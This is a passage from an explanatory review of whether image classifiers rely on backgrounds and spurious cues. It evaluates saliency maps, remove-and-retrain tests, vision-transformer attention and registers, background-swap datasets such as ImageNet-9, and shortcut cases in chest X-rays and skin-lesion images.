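None of these numbers shows whether the decision would change. For the earlier classifier with margin $3c+2g-1$, occlusion and LIME, applied to the margin, both give the cow 3 and the grass 2. Changing the constant from −1 to −4 leaves these scores the same, even though each region was sufficient on its own before the change and both are necessary after it.

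### Do the maps depend on what the network has learned?

A map that explains a trained network should change if the network's weights are replaced with random numbers. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this on Inception v3 in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replacing the weights from the last layer back to the first. The input gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, but the maps from guided backpropagation did not. Guided backpropagation is a version of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network.

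With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers randomised several blocks of layers, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. The outline survives because the formula multiplies the gradients by the pixel values, which puts the picture itself into the map. But the signs of the scores were scrambled almost as soon as the top layers were randomised, so the map no longer separated evidence for the class from evidence against it.

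In another test, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels. The networks memorised more than 95% of the training pictures but did no better than guessing on new ones. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, and the researchers thought an analyst could mistake the integrated gradients maps for legitimate ones. An edge detector, which uses no network, produces pictures much like some of these maps.

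Grad-CAM's pass is not clear-cut. On one measure of image similarity, its maps for Inception v3 stayed about as close to the originals as those of guided backpropagation. The failure of guided backpropagation is also open to dispute. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures containing two objects and trained different networks to name one or the other. Guided backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label, as the plain gradient did. So its maps can reflect what a network has learned, but they can look equally convincing when it has learned nothing. Passing the randomisation test shows only that a map depends on the weights, not that its brightest region matters most.

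### Removing the brightest pixels

A drop in accuracy after removing the pixels that a map ranks highest does not by itself show that the classifier relied on them, because removing random pixels can also make accuracy collapse. When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each ImageNet picture with the average colour, the accuracy of a trained ResNet50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on pictures altered in this way reached 63.53%, so most of the fall happened because the original network had not been trained on such pictures, not because information was lost.

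Their test, called ROAR (for "remove and retrain"), therefore trains new networks on the altered pictures. They removed between 10% and 90% of the pixels, in the order given by each method, and trained five networks for every combination. On three datasets, removing the top pixels chosen by the input gradient, integrated gradients or guided backpropagation reduced accuracy less than removing random pixels. Two methods that combine gradients from noisy copies of the picture, one by averaging their squares and the other by taking their variance, did far better than random. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran the test on CIFAR-10 and found that Grad-CAM also did well, whereas with integrated gradients accuracy held up until 70% of the pixels were gone.

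These rankings depend heavily on the shape of the holes. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, removed a random half of each picture in a set of bird photographs, either as scattered pixels or as a single rectangle. Retrained networks scored 71% with scattered pixels missing and 28% with a rectangle missing. Neighbouring pixels are so alike that a network can fill in scattered gaps, but it can't reconstruct a bird's head when the whole head is missing.

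Song and colleagues then blurred the heat maps, which makes the holes more compact. Blurring uses only the map, so it can't add information about the network, but it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. They also prove that a map can gain a better score while losing all its information about the network. Suppose a picture has two pixels and the label is the value of the first. Some networks use one pixel and some the other, and an accurate map marks whichever its network uses. A map that always marks the first pixel scores better, even though it is the same for every network.

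Grad-CAM may therefore have done well partly because its maps are coarse and smooth. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* also suggests this, and reports that smoothing its own method's maps made them perform as well as Grad-CAM's.

Gradients could also have scored poorly even if their maps were accurate. The positions of the removed pixels might reveal the original network's answer, as the selected pixels could in the experiments of Carter and colleagues, which would keep accuracy high and make a good map look bad. ROAR also measures what a new network can learn from the remaining pixels. If grass and cow both identify the class, removing the cow lowers accuracy only slightly, even if the original network used only the cow.

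### The husky and the wolf

Ribeiro and colleagues provided the best-known evidence that heat maps expose reliance on the background. They trained a classifier on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

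They then showed ten photographs, with the classifier's answers, to 27 graduate students who had all taken a machine learning course. Eight of the answers were right, but the classifier had called one husky in snow a wolf and one wolf without snow a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it told the animals apart. They answered the same questions again after seeing LIME's explanations of the ten answers.

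| | Before the explanations | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The experiment doesn't measure how often ordinary classifiers use snow, because Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately built one that did. It was a simple linear classifier that took its inputs from an early layer of Inception. Later papers sometimes wrongly describe the experiment as the discovery of a flaw in Inception v3.

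The study is better evidence that maps help people, though the conditions were favourable. Snow is easy to see and name, it appeared in the pictures shown, and both mistakes suggested that the classifier relied on it. Nearly half of the students had thought of snow before they saw any explanation. Some of the others might have thought of it on a second look without the maps, but the study had no comparison group to check this.

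### Suspected and unsuspected cues

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) ran a harder version of the test, planting one of three cues in the training pictures of a single class: a small hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. The pictures were X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees or photographs of dogs. They counted a network as reliant on the cue if adding it to other pictures switched more than 85% of them to that class, and as normal if no cue switched more than 10%.

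The table gives the results for the tag on hand X-rays, where the task was to judge the age of the bones. The figures measure how alike two maps look, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image.

| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag present: reliant network's map and a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
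| Tag present: normal network's map and a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Tag absent: reliant network's map and normal network's map | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

When the tag is present, the reliant network's maps highlight it. The maps of a normal network, which ignores the tag, also highlight it, though to a lesser degree. On the dog photographs, however, the gradient map matched the tag better for the normal network (0.76) than for the reliant one (0.71). A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence of reliance, even for someone who already suspects the tag. Adding the tag to other pictures and checking whether the label changes is a far more conclusive test, and the researchers used it to establish which networks were reliant.

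Someone who doesn't suspect the tag may inspect only pictures without it, and no map of those pictures can highlight it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues conclude from the bottom row that the maps don't reveal a network's reliance on the tag. By their rule of thumb, which treats 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, this holds most clearly for guided backpropagation, whose maps barely differ between the two networks. The other maps do differ, but a person inspecting a suspect network usually has no normal one to compare it with, and the difference wouldn't show that a tag was the cause.

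The methods did poorly on the blurred background even when the researchers knew about it. A heat map shows where the important pixels are, but not which of their properties matters. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that LIME has a similar limit. If a classifier labels sepia photographs "retro", hiding superpixels can't reveal why.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues asked 200 participants whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Participants who weren't warned about a spurious cue gave the network that relied on it a median rating of 4 without explanations and 3 with SmoothGrad maps. They gave the normal network 4 in both cases, so the maps may have raised some doubt, but 3 is not a rejection. With the maps, the reliant network's median was still 3 when participants were warned. The only group that clearly rejected this network,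 with a median of 2, had the warning and also saw scores from TCAV, a method that measures how strongly a class depends on a concept the user chooses in advance.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, more optimistically, that some explanations may be effective against unknown cues. More recent work has tended to support the worry about false alarms. *Feature salience* (2026) argues that maps highlight whatever stands out, whether or not it helps to predict the label. It reinterprets a famous case in which a heat map for a horse classifier highlighted a photographer's watermark. The watermark occurred mainly with one class, but that doesn't prove that the map highlighted it because the network had learned to associate it with that class.

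Other researchers compare maps across many pictures. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that a map can look valid simply because its picture lacks the cue. It describes a method called SpRAy, which makes a map for every picture of interest and groups similar maps, so that an unusual strategy may show up as a cluster. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) divides pictures into blocks, ranks the blocks by importance and tests statistically whether the rankings differ between networks over a whole dataset. This should work best for cues that stay in one part of the frame, like a tag in a corner. Both approaches make people more likely to notice an unsuspected cue, but they have the same weaknesses as the maps they use.

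### What attention maps show

Vision transformers already compute weights that can be displayed as a heat map. A typical vision transformer cuts a 224-by-224-pixel picture into 196 square patches and represents each as a list of numbers, called a token. Many also have a summary token, from which the network computes the class scores. In every layer, the network updates each token by adding a weighted average of information from all the tokens. The weights, called attention, are positive and add up to one. An attention map shows how much weight the summary token gives to each patch, usually in the last layer.

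By then, however, the patches have exchanged information over many layers, so a token at the position of an empty patch of sky may contain information about the cow. The map shows which positions the summary takes information from, but not which pixels that information originally came from.

In many vision transformers, a few patches in empty parts of the background get a large share of the attention. In 2024, Darcet and colleagues proposed that the network overwrites the tokens for these patches to store information about the whole picture, which loses nothing because a patch of plain sky, for example, is much like its neighbours. These tokens tend to have unusually large norms. When they added a few blank tokens, called registers, to the input to provide storage elsewhere, the bright spots disappeared from the attention maps, and accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly.

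Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) repeated these experiments on more networks in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*. In DINOv2-G, a large transformer trained without labels, a simple classifier correctly predicted an ordinary token's position in the image 45% of the time, but a high-norm token's position only 8% of the time. Classifying the object from a single token was much more accurate with a high-norm token, as the table of ImageNet accuracies shows.

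| Network | Ordinary patch | High-norm patch | Summary token |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-G (no labels) | 50.0% | 68.3% | 81.6% |
| OpenCLIP-B (images and captions) | 59.2% | 69.5% | 75.8% |
| DeiT3-M (class labels) | 69.2% | 79.0% | 81.1% |
| PVT-b2 (merges patches between stages) | 69.3% | 63.5% | 80.9% |

These results support the storage account for standard vision transformers. PVT-b2, which has a different design, shows the opposite pattern. Darcet and colleagues had associated high-norm tokens with large networks, but Baxevanakis and colleagues found them in small ones too. They also found patches in DINOv2-L that got a lot of attention without having a high norm.

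Information about the whole picture can include the background as well as the object. In *Decoding Register Tokens Preserves Global Scene Details*, Drexlin, Hense and Dippel (2026) reconstructed pictures from four registers alone. The reconstructions kept some of the colour and texture but lost much of the objects. A scene's overall colour could itself be a background cue, so a classifier could still rely on the background even if its registers store information about the whole picture.

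*Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing* (Ma, Garg and Lucey, 2026) traces how the stored information gets into background patches. In 100 photographs, Ma and colleagues selected the background patches that received more attention from DINOv2-L's summary than any part of the object did. These patches began taking in unusually large amounts of information from the summary at around layer 13. Their norms rose sharply at around layer 17, and the summary began to give them heavy attention at layers 18 to 20. When Ma and colleagues blocked all patches from receiving information from the summary, the average norm of the affected patches fell from 523 to 124, and their share of the summary's attention fell from 29% to 12%. Much of the information the summary later takes from these patches therefore seems to be information it already held. This copying doesn't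 fully explain the high norms, since 124 is still more than twice the norm of an ordinary patch.

### Is the background a shortcut?

Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, see the same behaviour as a defect in how transformers learn. They measure how similar each patch's final token is to the image's summary token, rather than using attention. They then take ImageNet photographs with a single marked object and check whether the most similar patch lies inside the box around it. For ResNets, which have no summary token, they use the average over all positions instead.

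| Training | ResNet | Vision transformer | Vision transformer with registers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class labels | 68.4% | 42.7% | 41.5% |
| Images and captions | 53.9% | 39.8% | 37.6% |

Registers therefore don't fix this problem, even though they remove the high-norm tokens. The 42.7% figure alone doesn't show a preference for the background, because the chance of a random patch landing in the box equals the box's average share of the image. But Shi and colleagues also report that background patches dominate the highest similarity scores.

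They then masked patches in the input picture and reran a transformer trained on class labels. Masking the highest-scoring patches didn't lower accuracy, even when more than half of the picture was masked, and sometimes raised it slightly. Masking the lowest-scoring 70%, which left only the highest-scoring patches visible, lowered accuracy by up to 60%. So on average, the pixels under the highest-scoring patches are neither necessary nor enough on their own.

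High attention to the background, or high similarity between a background patch and the summary, therefore does not necessarily mean that the decision relies on the background's pixels. Shi and colleagues nevertheless write that transformers use "semantically irrelevant background patches as shortcuts to represent global semantics", and at one point cite the masking result as evidence that transformers rely on the background. The result fits better with their other explanation, that information about the object spreads into background tokens during processing. If so, the "shortcut" is a path for information inside the network, not a spurious feature such as snow behind a wolf.

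The masking test doesn't fully settle the question. It ranks patches by similarity rather than by whether they show the object, so some background remains after the highest-scoring half is masked. Average accuracy can also stay the same even if the background decides the label in some pictures, as long as masking corrects as many errors as it causes. Neither result measures sensitivity, so a tiny perturbation of a high-scoring background patch might still change the decision.

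Shi and colleagues attribute the behaviour to image labels, which don't give the object's location, and to attention, which lets information pass between any two patches. When they restricted attention in a small transformer to small windows, the share of top patches inside the box rose from 50.1% to 59.8%, but accuracy fell from 72.3% to 63.9%.

The proposed remedy, LazyStrike, changes how the network forms its summary. It smooths the numbers within each patch's token and checks which numbers barely change, assuming that object patches are more stable under smoothing. For each entry of the summary, it then averages only the most stable patches. This raised the share of top patches inside the box from 42.7% to 55.1% for the transformer trained on labels. In a separate comparison, a network located objects correctly in 32.1% of photographs from one dataset when it averaged seven of its 49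 patches, compared with 15.3% when it averaged all of them. Its ImageNet accuracy rose only from 64.3% to 64.8%. The map can therefore improve greatly while accuracy barely changes, and neither figure shows whether the network became less dependent on backgrounds.

Registers don't reliably improve the maps either. Ma and colleagues used attention maps to outline objects and measured the overlap with the true outlines, where 1 is a perfect match. Registers raised the overlap from 0.47 to 0.61 for the largest DINOv2 network but lowered it from 0.55 to 0.52 for the next largest.

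Removing patches tests reliance more directly than reading attention weights. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (Kang, 2025) drops one token at a time and checks whether the tokens that matter lie on the object. A transformer can process an image with a token missing, so the method doesn't require a fill colour. Kang found that networks with the same design differed substantially in their reliance on spurious cues depending on how they were trained. But like occlusion, dropping single tokens can miss a cue that many patches share. If twenty patches of grass all provide the same evidence, dropping any one of them changes almost nothing.

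## How much do classifiers use the background of a photograph?

One test of whether a classifier needs the background is to remove it, or replace it with another photograph's, and see whether the classifier still gives the right answer. This is more direct than using heat maps or dropping tokens. The reverse test removes the object and keeps the background, to see whether the background alone is sufficient. These changes are far larger than adversarial perturbations, but they are closer to ordinary use, where a photograph may show a cow on a beach. Most of these experiments date from 2016 to 2024, and their results describe the networks of those years.

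### Blacking out the object

Zhu, Xie and Yuille (2016), in *Object Recognition with and without Objects*, blacked out the box around the object in ImageNet photographs and trained AlexNet, an early deep network, on what remained. They dropped training pictures in which the box filled more than half the frame. On test pictures with the object blacked out, the network chose the right one of 1,000 classes 14.4% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing.

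An AlexNet trained on whole photographs classified only 3.8% of the same pictures correctly. Backgrounds therefore contain much more information about the class than this network used when it could see only the background. The black boxes may also have lowered its accuracy, because its training photographs had none.

Zhu and colleagues then merged the 1,000 classes into 127 so that people could take the same test. Given only the background, volunteers named the correct class 18.4% of the time and AlexNet 41.7%. Given only the object, volunteers scored 81.3% and AlexNet 75.3%. The background comparison favours AlexNet because it had trained on 289,031 pictures with the object blacked out. The black box covering the object also shows its size and proportions, and a network can learn that a tall, thin box is more likely to hide a bottle than a car.

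### How ImageNet-9 separates the object from the background

In *Noise or Signal* (2020), Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues built a set of test pictures that lets researchers vary the object and the background separately. The set is based on ImageNet-9, a collection of ImageNet photographs in nine broad classes: dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish. Each class has 5,045 training pictures and 450 test pictures.

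A program called GrabCut found the outline of each object, starting from the box that ImageNet supplies. Xiao and colleagues checked the test pictures by hand and removed those with bad outlines. They then produced several versions of each picture:

| Version | Object | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Black box | Black rectangle | Unchanged |
| Tiled | Covered with copies of a strip of the background | Unchanged |
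| Silhouette | Black, in its own outline | Unchanged |
| Object only | Unchanged | Black |
| Same-class | Unchanged | From another picture of the same class |
| Random-class | Unchanged | From a picture of a randomly chosen class |
| Next-class | Unchanged | From a picture of the next class in a fixed order |

They first trained networks on the three versions without an object. These networks classified between 42% and 49% of the original test pictures correctly, compared with 11% for guessing. Some of this accuracy may come from the size of the hidden object. A network trained only on objects against black, which could not learn about scenery, still classified about 23% of the black-box and tiled pictures correctly, probably by using the size of the covered rectangle. That is well below the scores of the networks trained on backgrounds, so most of their accuracy must come from the scenery.

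### The background gap

The background gap is a network's accuracy on the same-class pictures minus its accuracy on the random-class pictures. Both sets are made by cutting out an object and pasting it onto a new background, which leaves rough edges and traces of the old background and can put a large dog in a scene photographed for a small one. Because both sets have these faults, the main difference between them is whether the new background suits the class. Comparing the random-class pictures with the originals would also measure the effect of the faults.

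The table gives the percentage accuracy of three ResNet-50 classifiers. One was trained on all of ImageNet, one on every ImageNet picture in the nine classes (about four times as many as ImageNet-9 contains), and one on ImageNet-9 alone.

| Test pictures | Trained on ImageNet | Trained on the larger nine-class set | Trained on ImageNet-9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.2 | 96.3 | 86.0 |
| Same-class background | 82.3 | 89.9 | 73.8 |
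| Random-class background | 76.3 | 75.6 | 53.6 |
| Background gap | 6.0 | 14.3 | 20.2 |
| Tiled, no object | 17.8 | 43.6 | 40.5 |

The ImageNet network's accuracy was 19.9 points lower on the random-class pictures than on the originals. It was 13.9 points lower even when the background came from the right class, so the background's class accounted for only the other 6.0 points. Without the same-class pictures, the network's dependence on backgrounds would have looked more than three times as large.

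The gap ranged from 6 to 14 points across five designs trained on ImageNet, and from 13 to 22 across five trained on the larger nine-class set. Xiao and colleagues tested two possible reasons for this difference but left it unexplained. Training with 144 narrow classes instead of nine broad ones reduced the gap by only 2.3 points, to 13.3, and increasing the number of training pictures hardly changed it.

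The gap probably misses some reliance on the background, because it counts only errors between the nine broad classes. If a network uses snow to tell a husky from a beagle, changing the snow may make it choose the wrong breed, but the answer still counts as correct since both are dogs. This affects the ImageNet networks most, because they learned to distinguish 116 kinds of dog.

### Choosing the worst background

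Xiao and colleagues also ran a harder test than random backgrounds. They pasted each object onto many backgrounds from other classes to find the most misleading one. For 87.5% of the objects, a ResNet-50 trained on the larger nine-class set predicted the background's class on at least one of these backgrounds.

This doesn't mean that a changed background fools the network 87.5% of the time. With a random-class background, the same network was right on about three pictures in four. The higher figure is a worst case over many attempts. If each test picture supplies one background, an object can meet up to 3,600 from the other eight classes. Suppose each had an independent chance $p$ of fooling the network. The chance that at least one succeeds is

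$$1-(1-p)^{3600}$$

which reaches 87.5% when $p$ is only about 0.06%, or one in 1,700. So the headline number alone would be compatible with a network that backgrounds almost never mislead.

The most effective insect background made the network classify 52% of the non-insect objects as insects. At least one of the insect backgrounds did this for 66.6% of the objects, so a single background was enough for more than three quarters of those. Most insect backgrounds fooled the network on few objects, while a small number fooled it on very many. Those few must contain strong evidence for "insect", at least for this network, and someone who photographed a lizard in such a place would have a good chance of getting the wrong answer without intending any attack.

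Like the noise attacks on background pixels, this search looks for the worst-case change to one region of the image, but it uses only real scenery and doesn't limit the size of the change.

### How many pictures need their background?

Xiao and colleagues also sorted individual test pictures by how changing each part affected the network's answer. They counted a picture as needing its background if the network classified the original correctly but failed on the same object with a background from a random class. This was true of about 35% of pictures for the ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-9. In only 3% of the original pictures, the background led the network to a wrong answer it would otherwise have avoided.

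Unlike the background gap, the 35% figure doesn't separate the effect of the new background's class from the effect of replacing the background at all. This network's accuracy fell by 32.4 points when the original backgrounds were replaced with ones from random classes, but it also fell by 12.2 points when the new backgrounds came from the same class. More than a third of the net loss could therefore come from pasting, or from losing the object's original scene, rather than from the new background's class. The figure also comes from the least accurate of the three networks in the table. On the larger nine-class set, the same design lost 20.7 points with random-class backgrounds and 6.4 points with same-class backgrounds.

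### More accurate networks use backgrounds more and need them less

As networks improved on ImageNet, they also got better at classifying backgrounds with no object. MobileNet-v3, the least accurate of the five ImageNet networks in Xiao and colleagues' main comparison, scored 15.7% on the tiled pictures, and the most accurate scored 20.6%. But their background gaps went the other way, from 13.6 points to 7.8. (The trend isn't perfectly regular. ResNet-50, which was in the middle for accuracy, had the smallest gap.)

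Sehwag, Oak and colleagues independently found the same pattern across 32 networks in *Time for a Background Check!* (2020). They covered the object with a white patch in 31,801 ImageNet photographs. ResNet-18 classified 74.3% of the photographs correctly before the object was covered and 0.89% after. The most accurate network classified 87.4% correctly before and 5.88% after. They then kept the object and replaced the background with plain white or a texture. All the networks lost accuracy, but the more accurate ones lost less.

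On another collection, VOC12, accuracy fell from 95% to 75% when the backgrounds were replaced with white and to 46% when they were replaced with textures. A texture may add misleading evidence as well as remove useful evidence. Sehwag and colleagues also had no equivalent of the same-class pictures, so the drops include any loss caused by the editing itself.

A network can use backgrounds better and still depend on them less, because one test measures whether the background is sufficient for a correct answer and the other measures whether a matching background is necessary. Suppose the object adds evidence $a$ for its own class, the background adds evidence $b$ for whatever class it suggests, and the network needs a lead of 1 to answer correctly. A weak network might have $a=1.5$ and $b=0.8$. It fails on the background alone and also when the object and background disagree, because the object's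 class then leads by only 0.7. A better network might have $a=4$ and $b=1.2$. It succeeds on the background alone, and when the two disagree, the object's class leads by 2.8. The better network extracts more evidence from both regions, but the gain is larger for the object.

Some of the rise in accuracy on backgrounds alone could be an artefact. Sehwag and colleagues note that ImageNet's bounding boxes don't always cover every object, so a picture of several ants may still contain one after masking. They compare networks with each other, assuming that such errors affect all of them, but a more accurate network is presumably better at recognising the remaining ant. Xiao and colleagues removed such pictures from their test set by hand, so their smaller rise is more reliable.

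### The same animals in new places

Pasted pictures always look somewhat artificial. Camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by animals, provide real photographs, each camera with a nearly constant background. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), Beery, Van Horn and Perona used 57,868 photographs from 20 such cameras in the American Southwest. They trained Inception v3 to recognise 15 kinds of animal in photographs from ten of the cameras, then tested it on new photographs from those ten and from nine others.

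| | Error at known locations | Error at new locations |
|---|---|---|
| Whole photograph | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Cropped to the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% |

On whole photographs, the error rate more than doubled at new locations. The two groups of locations had a similar mix of species overall, so a change in the mix probably doesn't explain the increase. But each camera had its own mix, so a network could do well at known locations partly by recognising the place and answering with the animal most common there.

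Cropping the photographs to the animal halved the gap in error between familiar and new places, from 22 percentage points to 11, but did not close it. In relative terms, error still rose by 140% in new places, compared with 115% for whole photographs. The crops still included some background in the corners of the box, and differences in lighting, camera type and viewing angle remained. Cropping also enlarges the animal, which by itself makes recognition easier. The experiment shows that the networks transferred poorly to new places, and that the surroundings were probably one of several causes.

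The often-cited example of a cow on a beach comes from the same paper. A commercial image-labelling service labelled cows in a mountain pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its five most confident labels included "water" and "seashore" but no animal. Beery and colleagues used three photographs to illustrate the problem, so the example doesn't give an error rate. Researchers still use their camera-trap pictures as a test. *WildIng* (2026) combines them with photographs from the Serengeti to study recognition across continents.

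### Tags on photographs of horses

A background cue can also be something other than scenery, such as a tag naming a photograph's source. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, examined two classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag in the corner. The pictures came from the photo-sharing site Flickr, and according to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the organisers and participants of the associated competition did not notice the tags for many years.

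One classifier used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises the small patterns in a picture, and the other was a deep neural network. Both recognised horses accurately. Heat maps for the older classifier were brightest on the tag, while those for the network were brightest on the horse and rider. Since heat maps can highlight parts of a picture that don't affect the answer, Lapuschkin and colleagues also edited the pictures. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the older classifier's "horse" answer and left the network's almost unchanged. Adding a tag to a photograph of a Ferrari changed the older classifier's answer from "car" to "horse".

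The researchers found a different weakness in the deep network, but only when they grouped its heat maps by similarity. The network required square inputs, so they had padded the edges of pictures that weren't square. In aeroplane pictures, this usually produced a smooth blue border, which the network had learned to use as a sign of an aeroplane. Changing the padding method strongly affected its answers.

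These edits are better evidence of reliance than the maps alone, but Lapuschkin and colleagues present them as examples and don't report how often the edits changed the label. "Clever Hans" in their title refers to a horse that became famous around 1900 for seeming to understand questions. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans had learned to respond to the facial expressions of the people asking.

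### Chest X-rays that give away the hospital

Mistakes of this kind matter most in medicine, where a classifier that seems to detect a disease may instead be detecting where a picture was taken. For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the hospital systems of Mount Sinai in New York, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Indiana University. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the X-rays were labelled as showing pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% at Indiana.

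A network trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH reached an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two places, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen X-ray with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. When the Mount Sinai and NIH X-rays were tested separately, the AUC was only 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for the NIH. The combined figure was higher because the network could also give every Mount Sinai patient a higher score than every NIH patient. A rule that did only this, ignoring the contents of the X-rays, reached 0.861.

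Zech and colleagues trained a network to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, and it was correct for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from both hospitals. They then tested whether being able to recognise the hospital affected pneumonia detection. To do this, they drew groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every group, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and only the split of those cases between the hospitals varied.

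| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | AUC at the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly pneumonia was correlated with the hospital, the better the network appeared to do on X-rays from the hospitals it was trained on. It did not improve on X-rays from Indiana, and seemed to do worse. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of the X-rays there showed pneumonia, but the widening gap between the last two columns is hard to explain unless the network was using the hospital to predict the disease.

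Part of the evidence of which hospital an X-ray came from was in the background. Radiographers place a small metal token in the corner of the picture to mark left or right, and the tokens differed between hospitals. But the network could identify the hospital without them. Zech and colleagues divided its final layer into 49 positions, and an average of about 36 each identified an NIH X-ray with at least 95% certainty. Traces of the scanner or of the image processing probably extend over the whole picture, including the lungs, in which case cutting away the background would not remove them.

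### X-rays without lungs

At the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, many researchers trained networks to detect the disease by combining one collection of COVID-19 X-rays with X-rays of other patients, some healthy and some with pneumonia, from other collections. In *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images* (2020), Maguolo and Nanni covered the middle of each X-ray with a black square that hid most of the lungs, then trained AlexNet to tell four collections apart. Its AUC was at least 0.92 for every pair of collections. A COVID-19 detector trained and tested on such a combination could therefore score very well without using the lungs, though this doesn't show that the published detectors did so. Maguolo and Nanni also trained networks on similarly masked X-rays to separate COVID-19 X-rays from all others. When the X-rays without COVID-19 in the test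 came from a collection left out of training, the AUC was only between 0.36 and 0.68.

Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) ran a fuller experiment in *Mask of truth*, using 93,203 X-rays from PadChest, which is labelled for many conditions. They chose five conditions, including pneumonia and effusion (fluid around the lungs), and trained networks on five versions of the images: complete, with the lungs blacked out along their outline, with a whole box around the lungs blacked out, with only the lungs visible, and with only the box visible. They then tested each network on all five versions.

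With the whole box blacked out in both training and testing, the AUC was still 0.74 for pneumonia and at least 0.85 for effusion. A simple model given only the patient's year of birth, sex and the direction of the X-ray reached 0.60 for pneumonia and 0.72 for effusion, so the networks were using additional information from the edges of the pictures. For all five conditions, networks trained on complete X-rays did better when the lungs were missing than when only the lungs remained.

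A radiology resident with five years' experience looked at a sample of the same pictures. In those with the lungs masked out, he found only 2 of the 35 conditions present. One was an enlarged heart, which remains visible when the mask covers only the lungs.

The precise lung mask somewhat overstates how much the networks rely on the background, because it counts the heart and the edges of the lungs as background even though they are medically relevant. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) uses a wider region, drawn around the lungs and heart with a small margin, which contained between 96% and 99% of the area that radiologists had marked as abnormal. The networks also did much better when Sourget and colleagues showed them the whole box instead of the lungs alone, as one would expect if they used the heart and the lung edges. The results with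 the box removed are harder to explain this way, because little of the relevant anatomy is left.

Sourget and colleagues found that a network classifying photographs of the back of the eye relied more on the medically relevant region than on the background. Doctors check for glaucoma by examining the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. A network trained and tested with the disc hidden reached an AUC of 0.58, where 0.5 is chance, while one that saw only the disc reached 0.78. When they slightly enlarged the visible area in the glaucoma pictures alone, the AUC rose to 1.0. The network was apparently using the size of the disc, which by itself isn't a sign of glaucoma. A network restricted to the relevant region can therefore still rely on a property that doesn't indicate the disease.

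### Ink marks and rulers on skin

Doctors sometimes draw on the skin around a suspicious mole or photograph it beside a ruler, and a classifier can learn to treat either the ink or the ruler as a sign of cancer. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* describes earlier work in which a network wrongly rated several harmless moles as more suspicious because of ink marks next to them. In *Skin Deep Unlearning*, Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei (2021) treat markings and rulers as known biases that training can reduce.

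Even the plain skin around a lesion may help a network classify it. *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets* (2019) removed more and more of the lesion from pictures and measured how well networks still did. Trivedi, Muppalla and colleagues report in *Improving Lesion Detection by exploring bias on Skin Lesion dataset* (2020) that networks could classify such pictures without any medically meaningful information. They suspected that the rectangular masks partly explained this result, because a lesion's shape matters in diagnosis and a rectangle hides it. Yet a network trained with masks that preserved the shape did no better than one trained without it.

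### Is the background legitimate evidence?

People also use context. Xiao and colleagues point out that the background may be necessary when the object is blurred or distorted, and Zhu and colleagues found that combining a network trained on objects with one trained on backgrounds worked better than using a single network. On ordinary ImageNet-9 pictures, the background helped the network far more often than it hurt. One could reasonably conclude that a classifier that ignored the background would be discarding evidence.

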